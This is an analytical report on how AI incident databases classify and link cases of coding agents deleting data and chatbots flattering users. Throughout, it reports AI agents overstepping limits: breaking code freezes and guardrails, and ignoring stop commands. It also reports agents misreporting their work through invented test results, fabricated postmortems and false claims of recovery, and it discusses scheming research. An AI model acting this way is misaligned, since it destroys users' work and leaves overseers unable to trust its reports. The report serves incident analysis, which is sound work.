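Suppose a researcher wants every case in which a system disobeyed an instruction and then misreported what it had done. A good search should at least find the Replit deletion, which is an obvious example. Going by the definitions and codes on the two pages, the available filters would perform as follows.

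| Filter | Finds Replit? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| MIT 7.3, entity AI | Yes | Also returns any unreliable system, such as a car that fails to detect a pedestrian |
| MIT 7.1 | No | Returns only cases that the model interpreted as a conflict of goals |
| MIT 3.1, false or misleading information | No | Returns chatbots' ordinary factual errors |
| AIM "Transparency & explainability" with "Economic/Property" | Yes | Could also return a lender that can't explain why it refused a loan |

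A search for entries coded both 7.3 and 3.1 in the MIT taxonomy would return nothing, because each entry has only one subdomain. AIID's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy has a field for the known technical failure, but nobody has applied that taxonomy to Incident 1152. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies AIID hosts covers the whole database. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its pipeline has classified every AIID incident, so the MIT tracker's own site is more complete.

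A text search works better than the classification codes. Searching AIID's descriptions for "instructions" and "incorrectly claimed" would find the Replit deletion, but searching for "lied" or "falsely" would not, and a researcher can't know in advance which words an editor chose. In AIM, no search for the false claim would find the incident, because the summary leaves the claim out.

A researcher who counts AIM search results can also undercount cases. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single page and would count as one case, but it covers a study of nearly 700 cases of the kind the researcher wants. Its summary mentions ignored instructions and deceptive behaviour.

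The description is more useful than the codes for finding incidents in which the same system did two things in a particular order. Each code applies to the whole entry and doesn't record order, whereas the description can record that an agent deleted data despite an instruction and then gave false advice about recovering it.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids fixed codes by having a language model read the reports to answer a precise question. The question must specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For this search, it might ask how many of the coding agents explicitly told not to make changes made them anyway and then gave a false account of them, per calendar year. The model also lists partial matches, which here would include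 agents that disobeyed but reported it honestly. In a test on chatbots and self-harm, the method found two fully matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It would probably find the Replit deletion however the incident was coded, but only because journalists had reported both the disobedience and the false advice.

### Capability failure or conflicting goals

The strongest alternative to "lack of capability" for the Replit entry is code 7.1, on AI pursuing its own goals. Its definition is broader than its name, covering systems that act in conflict with human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users", and it mentions deception. The Replit agent acted against Lemkin's wishes and gave him false advice, so a coder could choose 7.1 without deciding what the agent was trying to achieve.

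The earlier fake data and test results add some support. Simple unreliability should sometimes make a program look worse than it is, but the errors Lemkin reported mostly made it look better. However, he was more likely to complain about false successes than false failures, so his posts may exaggerate the pattern.

The case against code 7.1 is that a single event is poor evidence of a goal. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that a coding agent that deletes files may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or may have misunderstood or forgotten the instruction. They found that capability limits could also explain many of the more serious harms in their collection, including the deleted databases.

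One useful test is how an agent responds to being blocked. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a system that recognised it was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them, which is hard to attribute to a forgotten instruction. Replit's agent was never blocked, because nothing enforced the freeze.

If a coder must choose one code, 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness) is the safer choice, but it implies that the agent was unable to do better, which nobody has confirmed. The choice also affects trends. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. If the tracker files disobedient agents under 7.3, the number of those incidents could rise even while the category's share falls.

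Coding observed behaviour would avoid the dispute. One field could record whether the system acted against an explicit instruction, and another whether it made a false statement about its actions or their consequences. An editor could fill in both for Replit from the agent's messages and the successful rollback, without having to decide why the agent acted as it did.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, comes close to this. It defines deception as an "observable, materially misleading action or communication" and doesn't require proof of an inner state. But it requires evidence that the behaviour wasn't an innocent error, so the false advice about the rollback might not qualify if the agent lacked the documentation. A field for misreports would include the advice either way. Because that field would group honest mistakes with deliberate lies, any evidence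 of deception would need its own field.

### How "overreliance" shifts attention to the user

The definition of subdomain 5.1 describes users "trusting, or relying", whereas the title of AI Incident Database entry 1106 describes chatbots allegedly reinforcing delusional thinking. Someone who sees only the subdomain would learn that people had trusted chatbots too much, but would have no reason to suspect that the chatbots had been overly agreeable.

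The code is defensible because a flattering answer does most of its damage when somebody believes it, and trust built up over weeks of conversation was reportedly a large part of what went wrong in these cases. The entity code, "AI", also attributes part of the cause to the system.

Code 5.1 covers situations that call for different remedies. A person who relies on a chatbot in a medical emergency may need a clear warning to call a doctor. If a chatbot tells a person to stop taking medication, as some did according to Incident 1106, the developer needs to change how the chatbot answers. For sycophancy, that means changing the training rewards and adding tests, but a reader couldn't infer either remedy from the label "overreliance".

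The taxonomy has no subdomain for sycophancy, but some of its subdomains describe related model behaviour. Subdomain 1.2, on toxic content, includes harmful advice and encouragement. Subdomain 7.1 mentions reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. OpenAI's explanation of the April update describes a similar effect from the thumbs-up signal. There could therefore have been stronger grounds for coding an entry on the update as 7.1 than there are for the Replit deletion, because the evidence would come from the developer, which knew how the model was trained. The grounds are weaker for Incident 1106, which includes reports from before the update and systems from another company.

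### Schemes with fields for behaviour

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 have codes that describe agents' conduct more directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events and requires fields for the agent's role, its autonomy and what triggered the event. It lists the Replit deletion as AIR-2025-0061 and codes it as semi-autonomous, because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that Lemkin had delegated. It also separates failures without an attacker from attacks and security research. There are 92 records of such failures, few enough for the researcher in the example to read them all.

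The registry still has no separate code for false statements. The closest is "Rogue Agents", which comes from a list by the software security organisation OWASP and groups harmful and deceptive behaviour together. Sycophancy would mostly fall outside the registry, because an entry must involve a feature such as tool use or delegated authority. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

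*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, scores 44 cases separately for overreach and deception, with four levels of each, and finds elements of both in 25. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope, which again raises the question of what the agent knew. The report's examples of deception include lying to users and discouraging them from investigating falsehoods. METR took its cases from its own tests, publications by Anthropic and OpenAI, and private reports from companies, so the Replit deletion isn't among them.

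Other schemes distinguish between kinds of false statement. *AgentDecept* separates falsification, such as an invented test result, from equivocation, which is vague or evasive language that obscures a known problem. The Replit agent's first message that "something happened" could be equivocation, if the agent already had a record of its own command. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses the term "overselling" for presenting work as more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. That closely fits Lemkin's complaint about the unit tests, but checking it requires a full transcript, which he didn't publish. *Deviant Machines* (2026) has a category for fabrication directed at the person the agent works for. It also codes whether an action was visible separately from whether anyone had authorised it.

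*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) instead codes the causes of incidents. It divides them into system factors such as training and design, contextual factors such as the agent's inputs, and errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. OpenAI's reward signals would fall under system factors, but an investigator would need the missing logs to code the Replit agent's errors.

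California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, also has a clause on deception. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lemkin was a customer, so the clause wouldn't cover the false advice he received, even if the agent had meant to deceive him.

The classification system in *Scheming in the wild* is broad enough to try on both episodes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues look for misalignment (conduct that departs from the intentions of a user, developer or deployer) and covertness (hiding that conduct from human oversight). They score the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9 and count a case as an incident if it scores 5 or more. They rate harm on a separate scale. The table applies their published rules to the known facts of each episode.

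| Field | GPT-4o update | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Yes: flattery conflicted with OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes: the agent changed data during the freeze |
| Covertness | No evidence | Apparently: invented data and test results hid bugs |
| Strength of evidence | Below 5: no sign of a hidden aim | About 3 or 4 for the deletion alone, 5 or 6 with the false test results |
| Harm | Unclear: no injured person identified | Low: a routine correction restored the data |

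The scheme distinguishes the episodes well and records flattery as something the model did. But its purpose is to find scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so it would screen out the GPT-4o update before the count. Its instructions also exclude conversations in which the user seems paranoid or conspiratorial, which is sensible in a search for scheming but leaves out the users for whom a sycophantic chatbot is most dangerous. The dataset still includes at least one such case, a murder-suicide that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe as its most severe harm, though they doubt that the chatbot understood what it was doing.

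The study's handling of Replit is also a reason for caution about behaviour codes. Five posts from October 2025 to January 2026 had the same labels, for Replit and deleted data. The software grouped them, but a later review split them into five incidents because their dates were so far apart. Two of the posts concern the production database, and one of these mentions the code freeze and more than 1,200 executives. Another two describe Replit wiping a codebase during a test run, which is how some news outlets had misdescribed the July deletion. That deletion may therefore account for up to four of the study's 698 incidents, all dated months too late.

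### How consistently people and models apply codes

A field for disobedience or false statements is useful only if different coders would fill it in the same way. Researchers usually measure this agreement with kappa, the chance-corrected score that the MIT pilot used for severity. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) tested how well a model could identify the work tasks involved in an incident.

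| Study | What coders judged | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement of best or only model with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm | 10 incidents | 0.31 | Several models matched or beat 0.31 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Evidence of scheming | 52 posts | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match to a question on vehicle injuries | AIID incidents | 0.56 | 0.69 |
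| Mengesha and colleagues | Match to a question on chatbots | AIID incidents | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks involved | 100 incidents | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 with a revised prompt |

People agreed most about work tasks, which news reports often name, and least about severity, which takes more judgement. Deciding whether an agent disobeyed an instruction seems more like identifying a work task, while deciding whether it meant to deceive seems more like rating severity. This suggests that codes for behaviour would be more consistent than codes for goals, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

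The comparison between models and people isn't quite fair in the several rows where models appear to do better. In the MIT and *Scheming in the wild* tests, the score for people measures agreement between two reviewers, while the score for a model measures its agreement with the reviewers' consensus. A consensus removes some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also picked their 52 posts to include each behaviour they were looking for, and the coders gave one overall score instead of judging each behaviour.

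The MIT pilot tested the codes that appear on the Replit entry. Every model matched the reviewers' consensus on entity, intent and timing more often than the reviewers had matched each other. Agreement on these causal codes may be easy to reach if most incidents get the same ones, as the Replit and delusion entries did. On subdomains, some models matched the consensus less often than the reviewers had matched each other, by about one incident in ten.

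A model's classifications can also vary between runs. When the MIT team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 69%. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) accounts for this by classifying each AIID incident three times and keeping the categories that appear at least twice. This reduces random variation, but if the model misreads a description the same way every time, the classification will still be wrong.

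Incidents may be especially hard to classify from news reports, on which AIID and AIM mainly depend. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to classify 6,639 incidents and took agreement among the models as a sign of confidence. It treats the results for 342 AIAAIC records, which are written like journalism, as less reliable than those for security reports.

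Some of the schemes have no figures for how often coders agree. Slattery and colleagues haven't formally tested whether outsiders can apply the MIT taxonomy consistently. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 records, but that reviewer could see the existing labels, so they report no agreement score.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested scoring each incident's relevance to every category instead of forcing a single choice. Incident 1152 could then score highly on both 7.3 and 7.1, and Incident 1106 on both overreliance and harmful advice. A researcher looking for disobedient agents would get a shorter list, but would still have to open each entry to find out whether the agent told the truth afterwards.

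## Whether the records connect repeated behaviour

A developer reading about the Replit deletion may want to know whether other agents have done the same thing. By late 2026, AIID had about a dozen entries on agents that deleted data, tried to delete it or took down a live service. It had five ways of linking related cases, but these connected the Replit entry to only some of the others.

### AIID's five kinds of link

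| Link | How it works | What it offers for Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Groups a new case under the first reported one | Nothing |
| Editor's choice | An editor picks a similar entry | Gemini CLI's deletion of a user's files |
| Textual similarity | Software compares the wording of entries | Racist photo labels, a security robot in a fountain and a banned chess channel |
| Shared entities | Entries that name the same company, person or system appear on one page | Many other cases involving agents |
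| Roundup | Atherton sorts a period's new entries by theme | No theme shared with the later deletions |

In the AI Incident Database, a new case counts as a variant only if it has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one. Variants don't need an outside press report, so they could be a convenient way to collect complaints from ordinary users. But nobody has established what triggered the Replit deletion, so an editor couldn't tell whether a second case had the same cause.

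The editor linked the Replit entry to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* based only on a resemblance. Incident 1178, dated three days after the Replit deletion, involves Gemini CLI, a coding assistant from Google. The assistant reportedly tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. Its next commands moved a product manager's files and overwrote all but one of them. The systems were different, and apparently the causes were too, but in both cases a coding agent destroyed a user's work. Incident 1178 also has better evidence than the Replit entry, because an editor's note points to a purported record of the full conversation.

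The automatic suggestions are much worse. Five of the deletion entries show three suggestions each, and all 15 date from January 2014 to June 2020, before coding agents of this kind existed. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which allegedly posted racist messages in 2016, appears three times. Closer matches were available by the time AIID added its 2026 entries, so the software may be comparing new cases only with an old part of the collection. AIID invites readers to flag unrelated suggestions.

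Shared entities connect the records better. In late November 2026, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page connected Replit with most of the later deletions, but it left out the Gemini CLI case, the only one an editor had linked to Replit by hand, because that entry names only "Gemini CLI" as the implicated system. The page also covers a Chinese state-linked espionage campaign and Meta's AI-assisted layoffs, so a reader still has to pick out the deletions. The Replit entry also has a broader label, *Enterprise AI systems*, whose page includes an experimental Amazon hiring tool that allegedly displayed gender bias.

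Similar labels can also split related cases. AIID files Replit under "LLM-integrated code assistants" but files later incidents in which coding tools exposed private data under "LLM-powered coding assistants". The MIT codes can instead group unrelated cases. Replit and three of the later deletions have identical codes, but many failures that don't involve agents could have those codes too.

The roundups group incidents by when AIID added them. The one for August to October 2025 begins at Incident 1153, one number after Replit. Atherton listed Gemini CLI there under safety bugs and data exposure, alongside a hiring platform that had reportedly exposed applicants' data. In the roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton noted a "pronounced cluster" of agent incidents and gave agent and workflow failures their own category. Four of the category's seven entries are deletions, and another is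 a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service in which the coding tool Kiro was reportedly implicated.

That category separated failures during ordinary work from deliberate attacks. The next roundup, for May to July 2026, dropped the distinction, and Atherton put an agent that tried to delete its user's emails in the same group as ransomware and phishing. Anyone following agent failures through the roundups would therefore have to sort the later incidents into that category themselves.

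### The deletions after Replit

The later cases vary in how much freedom the agent had. Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, which can create or destroy a whole set of cloud servers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, an outdated file describing the servers had replaced the current one, and the agent then destroyed the DataTalks.Club course platform, including its database and automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service later restored a copy.

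The entry's title attributes the deletion to the agent, but Grigorev's own article, which AIID attached, is called "How I Dropped Our Production Database". Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* adds that Claude had advised against running two websites on the same infrastructure and Grigorev chose to do it anyway. By leaving this out, AIID's description overstates the agent's share of the responsibility.

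An agent in the coding tool Cursor was working in a staging environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent used a broad API token, a digital key to the company's hosting account, to delete the live database and its backups. The hosting provider, Railway, helped recover data.

The description doesn't mention that the agent had broken a rule. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. One of the headlines attached to the entry quotes the agent's admission that it had violated "every principle I was given". As with Replit, such an admission is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it should have prompted an editor to check the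 instructions.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is mainly about broken instructions. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to ask for approval before acting. It reportedly tried to delete emails anyway and ignored repeated commands to stop, until Yue shut it down on the computer where it was running. Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, in which a system condenses earlier parts of a long conversation to make room for more. That would explain why the agent acted without approval, but not why it ignored the later commands.

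Two cases involve personal files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) concerns Google's coding tool Antigravity, which reportedly ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, a command that deletes everything on a drive without asking for confirmation, while clearing a project's temporary files. The user said recovery largely failed. In *Incident 1441*, Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted about 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop computer. Apple's support staff later helped the family get them back.

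The entry on the photos doesn't record how the user learned of the mistake. Futurism quotes a screenshot in which Claude volunteered the information, beginning "I need to stop and be honest with you". Replit's agent first wrote vaguely that "something happened". An agent that promptly reports its mistake gives the user a better chance of recovering the files, but AIID has no field for whether the agent did so.

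Two more entries in the AI Incident Database concern deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. An editor linked them, and they cite the same four articles. In Incident 1671, the agent deleted most of Matt Shumer's files. In *Incident 1672*, Bruno Lemos had asked for sample data for local tests. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup command that emptied a table of users and any tables depending on it. The project's test settings pointed to the live database, so the command destroyed real records.

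The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673* is the closest match to the Replit case in the agent's alleged false claims, although it involved an outage rather than a deletion. A developer reported that an agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 went far beyond a requested login fix and took a website offline for 33 minutes. According to the database's *Gemini 3.5* page, the developer restored the service by hand. The agent then allegedly claimed to have restored it and fabricated records, including a postmortem. Google had not independently verified the account.

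More recent incidents listed on the AI Incident Database's page about agents include Claude Opus 5 reportedly resetting a live database (incident 1676) and Claude Code reportedly deleting about 48,000 project files along with their version history (incident 1719).

### What the entries record

The table shows whether each entry's own text or fields record five facts about the event. "No" means the entry doesn't record the fact, which may be because there was nothing to record. The rows follow AIID's numbering, with AIM's page on PocketOS last.

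| Entry | Breached instruction | Misreport | Model | Permissions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1152 Replit | Yes | Yes | No | No | Implied |
| 1178 Gemini CLI | No | No | No | No | Failed |
| 1424 DataTalks.Club | No | No | No | Partly: the destroy command "was allowed to run" | Yes |
| 1433 Antigravity | No | No | Gemini 3 | No | Largely failed |
| 1441 Claude Cowork | No | No | No | No | Yes |
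| 1469 PocketOS | No | No | Claude Opus 4.6 | Broad API token | Yes |
| 1542 OpenClaw | Yes | No | No | Partly: connected to the inbox | No |
| 1671 GPT-5.6 Sol, files | No | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | High-autonomy mode | No |
| 1672 GPT-5.6 Sol, database | No | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | Partly: test settings led to the live database | No |
| 1673 Gemini 3.5 | Partly: went beyond the request | Yes | Gemini 3.5 | Partly: a third-party set of autonomy rules | Yes |
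| AIM's PocketOS page | No | No | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No |

AIID's entries have become more technically detailed. Neither of the first two, on events from July 2025, names the underlying model or describes the agent's permissions. Of the eight entries added in 2026, five name a model and six give some information about permissions. Such detail helps other developers, because they can restrict a token or correct a test setting without knowing why an agent chose a particular command.

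The later entries do not clearly record agents' conduct better than the earlier ones. Of the eight later entries, only the OpenClaw entry plainly records that an agent broke an instruction, and only the Gemini 3.5 entry records a false statement by an agent. Some of these cases may have involved no explicit ban and no false statement. But the PocketOS entry omits a breach that the press had reported, so it is less complete on this point than the older Replit entry.

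Records of what agents were permitted to do are also still patchy. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that Antigravity was in "Turbo mode" and presents the case as a warning about tools that don't check with a human. AIID gives the exact command the agent ran but not the mode, so its readers can't tell whether the user had allowed the agent to run commands unsupervised.

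Two of AIID's ten entries in the table record a misreport, but this 20% isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents mislead their users after deletions. A "No" in that column could mean that the agent was honest, that nobody published its messages, or that an editor left them out. The Claude Cowork case is a "No", and a screenshot shows the agent admitting what it did.

Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely, which no tracker collects. The recorded cases tend to involve people whom journalists notice, including a venture capitalist, a director at Meta and an investor whose post had 4.5 million views. Cases involving less prominent users are easier to miss. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the developer Joey Kudish lost files to an unrequested cleanup and recovered them from backups.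 Neither of AIID's two GPT-5.6 Sol deletion entries names Kudish.

### How AIM groups the same cases

AIM can combine several people's experiences on one page. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers reports from multiple developers and mentions that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. Readers can see that the problem recurred without relying on an editor's link. But the summary doesn't distinguish a lost home folder from an emptied database, and a count of AIM pages would treat them as one event.

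Grouping can also join cases that don't belong together. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines files that an agent deleted by mistake with a security flaw that allowed an attacker to extract data silently. Both cases involved the same product and appeared in the news at about the same time, but they are different kinds of problem.

AIM's Replit page described the data loss but not the recovery, and its summaries of other incidents repeat this error. The OECD's page on PocketOS reports "significant data loss" without mentioning that Railway helped recover data. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) states that Grigorev "lost" the data, whereas AIID reports that the deletion put the data at risk and that a backup survived. A reader comparing these summaries could easily conclude that coding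 agents cause permanent losses more often than they do.

The trackers disagree about whether the OpenClaw agent deleted any emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) states that it deleted hundreds, while AIID states only that it tried. AIM also states in the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) that Antigravity bypassed safeguards, but there may have been little to bypass if Turbo mode had already turned off the request for approval.

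### Why the ChatGPT cases are harder to connect

AIID groups the individual ChatGPT cases mainly by the kind of harm. Its roundup for early 2026 lists nine entries under chatbots, AI companions and interpersonal or self-harm risks. Sycophancy might be relevant to some of them, such as a user's attachment to a ChatGPT "boyfriend" or a lawsuit alleging that GPT-4o encouraged a man's suicide. But the same category includes a case in which Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao reportedly insulted a user who wanted help with code, so the category is of little use for studying sycophancy.

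The shared entities are just as broad. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page covers any company that builds language models. It includes a recent case in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a 15-year-old's suicidal thinking. Because the label is so broad, it connects that case with the GPT-5.6 Sol deletions as readily as with another family's lawsuit.

Atherton's comment linking Incidents 1106 and 1151 through sycophancy appears only in a roundup. The GPT-4o label comes closest to linking cases by version, but it doesn't identify a particular version because OpenAI updated the model several times. Some titles also include "GPT-4o", while many others include only "ChatGPT".

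None of the links found connects these cases to the April update. The roundup for early 2026 covers most of the remaining incident numbers that might include an entry on the update, and its summary of the nine chatbot entries mentions no change to a model. If AIID has no entry on the update, editors could not have linked these cases to one.

### What a version field or parent entry would add

AIID can already record a specific version of a model. One incident has both a general label for Claude Opus 4.6 and the label "Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6", so readers can search by either one. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. An editor could similarly use one label for GPT-4o and another for the version OpenAI released on 24–25 April 2025.

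Such a field would need to allow "unknown", since most users can't tell which version they are talking to. It would also need to allow a range of dates, because a conversation that lasts for months may involve several versions. Dated transcripts from a lawsuit and the developer's release dates could help fill it in. In the Replit case, AIID doesn't name the Claude models behind the agent, so a search by model can't connect the incident with later cases involving Claude.

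A parent entry would describe the common problem once and link to the individual cases. AIID has started to build one for Quantum AI, a long-running investment fraud that uses fake videos of public figures. Atherton wrote in 2025 that work was under way to make Incident 1236 a "central node" for reports of the fraud. An entry on the April update could do the same for sycophancy by listing cases in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a false or dangerous belief.

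The comparison with Quantum AI is weak because Atherton links those reports on the grounds that the same fraud appears to be behind them, whereas the ChatGPT cases share a kind of behaviour that several versions may have shown. Readers could easily take a parent entry about the update to mean that the update caused every incident listed under it. Incident 1506, about a Pittsburgh man whose stalking and threats ChatGPT allegedly reinforced, would be especially easy to misread because AIID dates it 1 May 2025, just after the rollback. But its title doesn't name a model, and a date on the first of the month may be approximate.

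The two GPT-5.6 Sol entries show that incidents involving the same confirmed version don't necessarily share a cause. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said the company had investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions most commonly occurred when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can reach. The model tried to change `$HOME`, the setting that identifies a user's personal folder, to create a temporary one, then deleted the real folder by mistake.

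That closely fits Shumer's case, in which a second agent helping with the task misread `$HOME`, but not that of Lemos, whose test settings pointed to a live database. A developer who assumed both had the same cause might fix folder handling and leave databases exposed.

AIID could reduce this risk by stating what each link means, for example "same cause confirmed", "same version, different cause" or "similar behaviour, version unknown". The link between Lemos's case and Shumer's would get the second label. If OpenAI confirmed the cause, Kudish's case might qualify as a variant of Shumer's, since both involved a second agent and a wrong path. The cases of Raine and Lines could appear under an entry on the April update as "similar behaviour, earlier version", which would connect them with what OpenAI learned without attributing them to a version that didn't yet exist.
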